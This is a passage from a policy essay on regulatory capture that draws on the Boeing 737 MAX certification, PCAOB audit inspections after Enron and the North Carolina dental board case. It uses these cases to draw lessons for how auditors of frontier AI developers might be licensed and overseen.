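| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and a delegated engineer concurs | The description, apparently without the reason for it |
| 2015 | A delegated engineer asks whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS | Nothing |
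| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that gives MCAS more power at low speed; hours later, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | FAA test pilots learn of the redesign, but the officials who agree to the removal do not |
| June 2016 | A delegated engineer asks whether pilots can cope with repeated activation | Nothing |

According to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, Boeing chose the wording because "there may be a greater certification and training impact" if it stressed that MCAS was new. The simulator result mattered because federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing had no specific duty to disclose the result, and the committee accepted that some of the company's other failures to disclose information broke no rule either.

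The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated those too. The review team, led by a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It found that Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across several documents and had not updated some of them after redesigning the system. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind the analysis stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

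Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it new. The committee conceded that some documents named the system and described it as new. But an official who knows that a system exists may not know that it depends on one sensor or has become much more powerful since the last briefing.

The FAA was partly responsible for its own ignorance. Its test pilots in Seattle knew about the redesign because they had flown the tests, but they did not tell the office that oversaw Boeing or the group that set training requirements. Both found out after the first crash. Auditors at the Department of Transportation (DOT) concluded that the FAA had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX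 Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the auditors also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. This is more worrying than a breach would have been, because following the same process better would not have prevented the failure.

### Pressure on the delegated engineers

Boeing surveyed its delegated staff in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39%, or about 200, said they had experienced what they saw as undue pressure, four in five of them more than once. The survey also found that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of working for Boeing and the FAA at once.

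Only about a third of the delegated staff answered, and people with complaints may have been more likely to do so. Even if nobody else had felt pressure, 200 people would still be about one in seven of the whole unit. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure, but that is little evidence of whether they dared to report it.

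Boeing's procedures also made it hard for delegated engineers to raise doubts with the FAA. They had to try to settle a problem inside the company first, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Engineers could contact the FAA directly only on technical matters, to understand an approved method of showing compliance, and then had to give Boeing's unit a summary of the conversation. In 2016, when one of them questioned repeated MCAS activation, colleagues replied that the design violated no real requirement. Boeing made minor adjustments, and the question stayed inside the company.

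### FAA engineers whose managers overruled them

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. The office had to oversee the 1,500 delegated staff and do the certification work that the FAA had kept. It had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the job.

When these and other FAA specialists did object, they sometimes lost. None of the three disputes that the House committee documented concerned MCAS.

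A former FAA engineer said a colleague had proposed enclosing the 787 Dreamliner's lithium batteries in a steel container. Managers left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which decided against it. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container.

The dispute over the MAX concerned the rudder cable, which fragments from an exploding engine could sever. At least six FAA specialists refused to accept the method managers proposed for Boeing to show compliance. A review panel agreed with the specialists in January 2017, as did the board that had convened it. The responsible manager replied that the agency had followed its rules and procedures. The FAA certified the aircraft in March, although the committee counted at least 18 officials who had recommended otherwise.

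Two years later Boeing removed copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning. It built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before it sought or received approval. The FAA's oversight office rejected the change on 22 February 2019, Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. One FAA official thought Boeing had deliberately built the wings first so that it could cite the cost of scrapping them. A senior FAA manager replied that a company may build what it likes at its own financial risk, as long as it delivers nothing the agency hasn't approved.

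The specialists were right about the batteries. Nobody has linked the cable or the foil to an accident, so the managers' decisions on those two may have been defensible. But the managers explained them badly, and engineers who see 18 colleagues overruled without a convincing answer are less likely to raise the next objection.

### Capture or ignorance

In a report written by its Democratic staff, the House committee blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture". The term fits some of the report's evidence much better than the rest.

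The evidence on MCAS suggests that the FAA mainly lacked knowledge. The 2013 minutes show the intent that Carpenter and Moss require for capture, since Boeing's staff set out to reduce scrutiny. But they did this by playing down the software, which would have been unnecessary if the FAA's engineers had already thought as Boeing did. The international reviewers believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. If they are right, the engineers would have done their job had they understood the software.

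The rudder cable and the lightning foil are more likely cases of capture through a shared outlook. In both, FAA managers had their experts' advice and still sided with the manufacturer. In an FAA survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, though only a quarter of the staff invited across the wider safety organisation replied. 71% of respondents thought their immediate manager supported safety, which suggests the problem was higher up. None of this proves that Boeing had shaped the senior managers' views. They could have been responding to Congress, which had told the FAA in 2012 to work with industry on its certification process.

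The evidence on job moves is weaker. Ali Bahrami, who ran the FAA directorate responsible for large aircraft, and a Boeing adviser on delegation co-chaired the committee that carried out that instruction. The FAA then expanded the ODA programme on the committee's recommendations. Bahrami left to work for the industry's trade association and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety, after the agency had certified the MAX. His career shows how small the group of senior people in the regulator and the industry was, but not that anyone went easy on Boeing in the hope of a job.

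The remedies also differ. Barring staff from moving between the agency and the industry would not have helped the FAA learn about the simulator test, and hiring more engineers would not have stopped managers from overruling them.

### The case for delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate certification work, and the international reviewers thought even extensive delegation could be safe if the authority stays engaged. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

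Defenders of delegation can also point to the industry's safety record. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on roughly ten million flights a year. Even *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the DOT Office of Inspector General's critical 2021 audit, begins by acknowledging that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record.

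That record supports delegation in general more than it supports the ODA. The ODA was fully in place only from about 2009, and many of the airliners flying in the following decade had designs the FAA had certified under the older system. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve much of the credit. The House committee counts the 787 and the MAX as products of the ODA years, and the FAA grounded both. Two models from one company are a small sample, and the committee did not examine any other manufacturer's unit. Still, I don't think the airlines' record shows that a company can safely manage its own examiners.

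### The 2020 law and the door plug

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, several provisions of which address specific failures in the MAX case. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. Before the FAA delegates the decision on whether a novel critical feature complies with its rules, it must check the underlying assumptions about how pilots will behave. The manufacturer still picks the engineers who act on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA approves each one and assigns its own advisers to them. The engineers may speak to the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with them risk a fine.

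The law left the engineers on the company's payroll. Two months later, the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that Boeing's structure did "not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent" (quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). It made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted, but doubted that the agency could spot the next serious risk at Boeing. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and furloughs.

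Weak enforcement was a separate problem. In a 2015 settlement, Boeing paid $12 million over quality and compliance failures, after making more than $80 billion in gross profits over five years. Between 2012 and 2019, enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification offices fell by 90% as the agency turned to counselling and training instead. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the congressmen who had led the House inquiry, were still complaining to the inspector general that the FAA was reluctant to consider civil penalties over the MAX.

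On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the job. This was a manufacturing fault, so the 2020 law's design rules could hardly have prevented it. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that June that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. TÜV had also relied too much on paperwork at PIP. The FAA put more inspectors in the factory and limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month.

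The FAA had already withdrawn Boeing's delegated power to issue the final safety certificate for each new aircraft, first for the MAX in 2019 and then for the 787 in 2022. At the end of September 2025 it returned part of that power, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This is a useful model for AI because an agency that can withdraw one task and return it gradually can make a more credible threat than one that can only revoke a whole licence. This works only if the agency has the staff to do the task in the meantime.

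### Where AI auditors come from

Most of the people best able to audit a frontier developer learned the work at one. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI. Stricter limits on job moves than those in California's AB 1405 would reduce conflicts of interest, but would also reduce the number of qualified auditors, who may already be scarce.

The government recruits from the same small group. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has tested models under voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024. In 2026 its new head was dismissed within days, which shows that finding a qualified person is only part of the difficulty. Whichever agency licenses auditors will need staff who can tell a good audit from a poor one. Otherwise, like the FAA's Boeing office, it will approve work that it lacks the time or knowledge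 to question.

### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

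OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements reverse the ODA, under which Boeing's own employees were supposed to act for the FAA. METR's assessors are outsiders working inside the developers. An assessor with broad access to a developer might come across the equivalent of the 2013 minutes or the simulator test, which an auditor working from submitted documents would almost certainly miss. The risk is that people who spend months among a company's staff begin to see problems as the staff do. Rotating them would help, but some of the knowledge that makes them useful would be lost. METR's presence at both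 companies may let it compare them, but it also shows how few organisations can do this work.

Embedded assessors are less independent than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank cannot remove them. An embedded assessor is there because the company agreed to it, and may hesitate to publish something that puts the next agreement at risk. The redaction rights would matter less if a regulator could see the full text, as it would under the FRONTIER Act.

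Auditors with inside access also need a duty to report what they find to the regulator. Boeing's delegated engineers knew about the slow pilot response and the single sensor, but no rule required them to tell the FAA. The FRONTIER Act's urgent reporting duties cover only imminent dangers and earlier findings that turn out to be wrong. An unproven doubt, which is all Boeing's engineers had in 2015 and 2016, could go unreported for months until the next regular report.

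## Inspecting the auditors: company accounts since Enron

A licensing agency that approves an auditor must still check whether the auditor does good work. There is a long record of such checks in accounting. American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to hire independent auditors since the 1930s. Accounting firms used to inspect one another, but since 2003 a national board has inspected the auditors of these companies. Some people propose a similar board for AI.

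### Auditors reviewing one another

In 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's own association, set up a section for firms that audited public companies, which eventually had about 1,200 members. Members reviewed each other's work every three years, CNN Money (2002) reported. The reviewers tested whether a firm followed its own quality controls, according to the last annual report of the Public Oversight Board (2002), the private body that supervised the system.

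Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, another of the five largest accounting firms, in 1998 and reported no problems. In December 2001, Andersen's client Enron, a Texas energy trader, went bankrupt after admitting that it had overstated its earnings. Deloitte released its next review of Andersen a few weeks later. Andersen had asked for extra scrutiny because of Enron, and Deloitte said it had independently decided on more checks. Deloitte still found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*.

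A review of general procedures could easily miss one bad client. Reviewers also had little reason to be harsh, because there were only five large firms and each could expect a rival to review it before long.

Andersen was Enron's consultant as well as its auditor. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry by a committee of Enron's own board, found that Enron had used private partnerships to hide debts and losses, and that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on some of these deals. Andersen's auditors then had to judge transactions on which their own firm had advised.

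Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of over $9 billion, so its fees alone do not explain Andersen's leniency. By the earlier condition for honest reporting, Andersen should have audited Enron strictly. That condition probably fails here because it treats the firm as one person. Some partners in Houston got most of their business from Enron, while the damage to Andersen's name would fall mostly on colleagues elsewhere. A large IVO could have the same problem if the careers of the team auditing a developer depended on keeping that developer happy.

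The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had tried to ban this double role in 2000. According to Cray's advocacy-magazine article *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?*, the ban failed after members of Congress threatened the SEC's funding. The SEC settled for weaker limits and made companies disclose what they paid their auditors.

Andersen admitted to shredding Enron documents, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, and it had to stop auditing public companies (CFO Brew, 2025). By then peer review had lost its supervisor, the Public Oversight Board. In January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, proposed a new private overseer without consulting the board, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*. Three days later the board voted to dissolve itself.

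### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted misstating its accounts by billions of dollars. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body with public powers that works under the SEC. Its main provisions were:

- **Registration.** Only a firm that has registered with the PCAOB may audit an American public company.
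- **Inspection.** The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.
- **Consulting.** An auditor may not sell an audit client most kinds of consulting, such as bookkeeping or designing its financial software. It may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee agrees.
- **Rotation.** The partner in charge of an audit must hand over after five years, though the firm itself can stay indefinitely.
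- **Hiring.** An audit committee of independent directors, and not the executives, chooses the auditor and sets its fee.
- **Job moves.** A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that audit for the firm within the past year.
- **Funding.** Public companies, and later also stockbrokers, pay for the PCAOB through a compulsory levy.

Like the first of these provisions, California's AB 1405 registers AI auditors, but it doesn't require the state to inspect them regularly. Its rules on job moves are also looser.

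The levy was meant to protect the new board from the kind of threat Congress had made to the SEC in 2000. For 2026 it came to $306.0 million, of which public companies paid $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). The board doesn't depend on the auditors or an annual vote in Congress for this money, but the SEC must approve its budget.

The act did not change who pays the auditor. Ten years later, critics quoted by Insurance Journal (2012) still complained that companies paid their own auditors and that four firms dominated the market.

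### One inspection from start to finish

In 2025 the PCAOB inspected KPMG, one of those four firms. Its inspectors picked 64 audits of companies whose financial years had mostly ended in 2024. They chose 48 in which they saw a higher risk of error, and another 12 at random so that the firm could not predict the choice. A special team picked the last four to study current topics, such as work that KPMG had sent to offshore service centres. The inspectors looked at part of each audit, usually the hardest.

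The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) sorts the results by seriousness. Part I.A lists eight audits where KPMG signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, and this is the figure newspapers quote. Part I.B covers lesser breaches of the standards, and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of independence rules.

A Part I.A deficiency often means that the auditor trusted something it should have tested. One of Ernst & Young's clients had set aside no money for tax on foreign profits because it planned to keep them abroad. The auditors checked those plans only by asking the company's managers, according to the PCAOB's (2026) report on the firm. TÜV Rheinland made a similar mistake at PIP.

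A company's accounts may be correct even if the audit was deficient. None of the deficiencies that inspectors found at the four largest firms in 2025 led them to identify a wrong audit opinion. But inspectors often cannot tell whether an opinion is wrong, because they see only the auditor's files and what the company has published. They have no direct access to the company's books or managers. A PCAOB inspection therefore differs from the back-checks in Gujarat, and an auditor who invented convincing files might pass. The extra assessments that the FRONTIER Act allows would be closer to a back-check.

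The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board. It can then ask the SEC to review the final version, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) explains. The author, George Kramer, was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years. The board published the KPMG report on 13 August 2026, more than 18 months after most of the financial years it covered had ended. The report identifies each company only by a letter and an industry, so investors cannot tell whose audit was poor.

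In Part II of its inspection reports, the board criticises firms' general quality controls. The law forbids it to publish these criticisms if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to improve, but it can delay the release of criticisms for years. According to Treasury & Risk (2011), the board first published such criticisms of a Big Four firm in October 2011, from a 2007 inspection of Deloitte.

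### What the deficiency rates measure

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
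| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The rate for the Big Four together fell from 26% to 20% and then to 8%.

Inspectors favour risky audits, so none of these figures is the share of all a firm's audits that are deficient. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, of which 100 are risky. If a quarter of the risky audits and 5% of the others are deficient, the firm's true rate is 7%. Inspectors who pick 48 risky audits and 16 ordinary ones will find a rate of 20% on average. If they pick 24 risky audits and 40 ordinary ones the next year, the average rate will fall to 12.5% even though the firm has not improved.

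The real selections show a similar gap. Across the four reports for 2025, including the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors found deficiencies in 19 of the 192 audits they chose because of their risk. Among the other 64, they found deficiencies in only one, at PwC (PCAOB, 2026). Those 64 are not a proper random sample, because the special team chose 16 of them.

However, the mix of risky and ordinary audits barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so it cannot explain the recent fall in the deficiency rate. Deficiencies became rarer in both groups. Among audits chosen for risk, the rate fell from 27% in 2023 to 23% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Among the rest, it fell from 12 out of 59 to five out of 63 and then one out of 64. Either the audits improved or the inspectors became easier to satisfy.

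### Whether inspection improves audits

Much of the early effect came from auditors leaving the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, counted more than 600 small auditors that stopped auditing public companies after the act. These firms were worse on average than those that stayed. They had more often avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules, and reviewers and inspectors had criticised them more severely. Their clients' new auditors were more likely than the old ones to warn that a company might not survive the year.

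Some of the 600 may have left because of the cost of compliance rather than fear of inspectors, and a new auditor may be more cautious about a client it barely knows. Even so, the pattern is consistent with inspection driving out weak firms.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB could inspect only some of these auditors, because some governments did not allow inspections on their territory. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a company might not survive, reported more weaknesses in companies' financial controls and allowed less manipulation of earnings. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect audits, but the threat of inspection seems to matter. Access can be hard to get, and the PCAOB could not fully inspect audit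 firms based in China until 2022.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020), has the strongest research design. Inspection began to cover companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, which helps to separate the effect of inspection from that of the other reforms of those years. Once a company's auditor was covered, the company's share price reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings, and trading rose more when it filed its annual report. Investors apparently trusted the reported numbers more. This doesn't show that the numbers became more accurate, though investors have good reason to be careful, since they can lose money by trusting bad accounts.

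The PCAOB's inspectors may be more independent than the peer reviewers who preceded them but publish less useful reports. In *Auditing the auditors* (2010), Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found that audit firms did not gain or lose clients according to what the inspectors had written about them. Peer reviewers gave each firm an overall verdict and disclosed its weaknesses in quality control, whereas the PCAOB gives no overall verdict and keeps most of those weaknesses confidential.

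Inspection has also not made deficient audits rare. In 2024, more than 20 years after the act, inspectors found problems in 39% of all the audits they examined, down from nearly half the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025).

### KPMG and the leaked lists

KPMG's inspection results in the early 2010s were worse than those of its main rivals. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB inspector, who brought confidential documents with him. Over the next two years, contacts still at the PCAOB leaked lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. One of the leakers hoped for a job at the firm.

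KPMG received the 2016 list soon after finishing the audits, while it could still complete its files. Senior staff ordered new reviews of the chosen audits and had the paperwork improved before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a partner was warned about an inspection and reported the warning. KPMG dismissed those involved and paid the SEC $50 million in 2019. The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training tests.

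The scheme worked because inspectors choose only a few audits and judge each one from its files. A firm that knows which audits they will choose can polish only those files, improving its deficiency rate without improving its audits. Keeping the selection secret would not solve this for AI auditors, because an IVO with three clients can guess which audits an inspector will examine without a stolen list. The inspector would have to hide something else, such as which of the IVO's tests it planned to repeat.

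### One firm the SEC could close and four it could not

BF Borgers, a small firm in Colorado, audited hundreds of mostly small public companies. In May 2024 the SEC accused it and its owner of a fraud that affected more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, staff copied the previous year's files, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that had never taken place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted a permanent ban from SEC work.

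PCAOB inspectors had already reported serious deficiencies in the firm's audits, yet it kept its registration and its clients until the SEC stepped in. This was a failure of enforcement. Once the SEC acted, it could close the firm overnight. The clients had to find new auditors quickly, but other firms did similar work.

Closing one of the Big Four would be much harder. They audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. Few other firms could audit a global bank, and a company often cannot choose from all four, because a firm may not audit a company it also advises. Andersen's collapse had already reduced the number of large firms from five to four. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had misdirected the jury, but this came too late to save the firm. That same year, prosecutors had evidence that KPMG had sold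 illegal tax shelters. They let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial, partly because they feared destroying another large auditor.

The PCAOB has mostly been lenient with the large firms. By 2019 its inspectors had found 808 seriously deficient audits at the American Big Four, but the board had brought only 18 enforcement cases against the firms or their staff, according to *How an Agency You've Never Heard Of Is Leaving the Economy at Risk* (2019), by the Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group. That is few cases, even allowing that many deficiencies are honest mistakes that the firm then corrects and that don't deserve a penalty.

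Penalties rose under Erica Williams, who chaired the board from January 2022 to July 2025. The board imposed $83.0 million in her time, 76% of all the penalties in its 23-year history, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. In 2022 the SEC fined EY $100 million in a single case, after its auditors cheated on ethics exams and the firm misled investigators about it. A firm with billions in revenue can afford a fine of that size, and few people expect the regulator to go much further.

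In the earlier model's terms, q is fairly high for a Big Four firm, because inspectors come every year, but r is close to zero. Smaller sanctions could partly make up for this. A regulator can bar individual partners, or temporarily stop a firm from taking new clients, without depriving any company of its auditor. Barring partners also punishes those who, like Andersen's partners in Houston, have more to gain from the client than to lose from damage to the firm.

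### Who controls the board

Congress tried to protect the PCAOB from politics by having the SEC appoint the board's five members and allowing it to remove them only for serious misconduct or neglect. A campaign group and a small Nevada accounting firm that had received a critical inspection report challenged this arrangement. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the arrangement was unconstitutional. The court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. It held that protecting board members from removal as well left the president with too little control over people who exercise executive power.

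The court struck out the members' protection and left the rest of the board's powers in place. Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss members at will, and has done so under presidents of both parties. It replaced the entire board in 2017, under Jay Clayton, who now leads the White House task force on AI. It dismissed the chair in 2021, under President Biden.

In 2025 the House of Representatives went further and passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. Williams left in July, and in January 2026 the SEC named new people to four of the five seats. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at EY, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*.

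The SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the board, 9.4% below the year before, and cut the board chair's pay by 52%. SEC chairman Paul Atkins called this "a crucial check" on the board's authority over audit firms and on the risk of excessive burdens (CFO Brew, 2026). Atkins has a point, because a board that can fine firms and collect a levy from every public company should be accountable to someone. But although the levy kept the board's funding out of Congress's control, it didn't protect the board from the SEC.

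By late 2026 the board was still inspecting, but with less money and a milder agenda. In June it proposed to drop a rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its office for investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its plan for 2026 to 2030 would direct enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, and it set a 2027 budget of $350 million, subject to SEC approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It still pursued enforcement, however, and in November set up five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

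Kramer suspects that this pressure helped to produce the low deficiency rates for 2025. By his calculation, the Big Four's improvement would happen by chance only once in 14,000 times, and the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. The board had dated the four previous reports on the same day, but it dated the new ones across nine weeks, with EY's last. That would fit a dispute over draft findings, and a law firm had told auditors that there had never been a better time to challenge such findings. Worldwide, the same six accounting networks were doing worse. National regulators found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Those regulators choose and judge audits in different ways, so the comparison is rough.

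The timing counts against part of this theory. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) reported that the acting chair announced lower preliminary deficiency rates in September 2025, before any of the new members arrived. A week later, EY forecast a rate below 10%, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. A rate just under 10% would have meant six deficient audits, and the final report listed three. The new board could have removed three findings, but that would explain little of the fall from 18 the year before. Inspectors might have become more lenient earlier, after the attempt to abolish the board, but no public evidence shows that they did.

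This does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because nobody has shown that the firms caused inspectors to lower their standards. That is hard to show because the law keeps draft findings and firms' challenges confidential. Kramer suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors what changed between the draft and the final report, since auditors are free to tell them.

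## Established firms using safety rules to keep out rivals

The large accounting firms have reason to want milder inspections, but an established firm can also gain from strict rules if they cost its rivals more. Stigler was mostly worried about this kind of regulatory capture, and critics now accuse AI developers of it.

### Why a fixed cost favours large firms

Part of the cost of an audit has little to do with the size of the company. The auditor has to learn how the developer works, run its tests and write a report, however many customers the developer has. Suppose that a yearly audit costs $5 million:

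| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $25 million |
| Audit fee | $5 million | $5 million |
| Fee as a share of revenue | 0.025% | 20% |

In practice the large developer would probably pay more, because it has more models and staff to examine. Even at ten times the price, the fee would be only 0.25% of its revenue. The large developer might also profit from the rule. If the small developer would have taken $20 million a year of the large one's profit but gives up instead, the large developer is $15 million better off after paying the fee.

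Established firms often help to write the entry rules as well. Officials consult these firms because they know the work, and the firms can suggest conditions that they already meet. Some licensing laws exempt people who already do the job, so only newcomers have to qualify. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) point out in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* that this fits the observation that existing workers often support licensing.

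### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes how self-interested firms and sincere campaigners can end up supporting the same rule. The title refers to American laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s and was surprised to find that some companies feared losing costly rules that applied to them.

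The two groups usually want different details. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, written 16 years later, Yandle explains that bootleggers would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want less competition, not less drinking. Pollution rules introduced in the United States in 1977 attracted a similar pair of supporters. The rules required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers, which clean its smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed this. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States did too, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.

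Yandle's signs that a rule serves established firms include stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for existing businesses, and a required technology where a required result would do. These signs are useful, but his theory of bootleggers and Baptists fits almost any rule. Yandle wrote that once people know the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "seem to come out of the woodwork". Carpenter and Moss made much the same objection to Stigler, since nearly every rule benefits somebody. The Baptists, who support a rule to prevent harm, may also be right about the harm even if others profit from the rule.

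### The dentists who regulated their competitors

A dispute over teeth whitening in North Carolina is an unusually well-documented case of a profession using its licensing agency against cheaper rivals. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the agency was a state board with eight members. Six had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists, hygienists elected the seventh, and the governor appointed the eighth to represent consumers. The law gave public officials no way to remove an elected member.

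Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003, people without dental licences were doing it more cheaply in places such as shopping malls and salons. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. The board opened an inquiry led by one of its dentist members, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. Eight of the ten board members in those years had earned substantial fees from whitening.

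From 2006 the dental board sent at least 47 letters to 29 whitening businesses and their suppliers, telling them to stop. Many warned that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. The board had no power to give such orders. It could have asked a court to stop the businesses, but the law did not specify whether whitening was dentistry, and a judge might have questioned whether it was. The board also urged 11 mall operators not to rent space to the whiteners and persuaded the state's cosmetology board to post a warning to beauticians, after which non-dentists stopped offering the service.

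The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case against the board in 2010. Commissioner Rosch, in *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*, examined the evidence that whitening by non-dentists was dangerous and found very little. Neither the board members nor their expert witness could cite any clinical evidence of harm. The board relied on four reports of injury:

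- Two had no investigation or medical records behind them.
- In the third, a dentist found bone loss and an infection, but neither had anything to do with the whitening.
- The fourth was more serious, though the injuries did not seem to be permanent and an earlier condition may have caused them.

The board received its first complaint of injury in February 2008, two years after it sent its first letter. The board's own economist agreed that excluding the competitors would tend to raise prices, although nobody calculated by how much.

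The board argued that it was exempt from federal competition law because it was a state agency. The Supreme Court had allowed states to restrict competition since 1943. The court ruled six to three that a board controlled by people active in the market they regulate is exempt only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises what the board does. Nobody had supervised the letters, and state officials may not have known that the board was treating whitening as dentistry.

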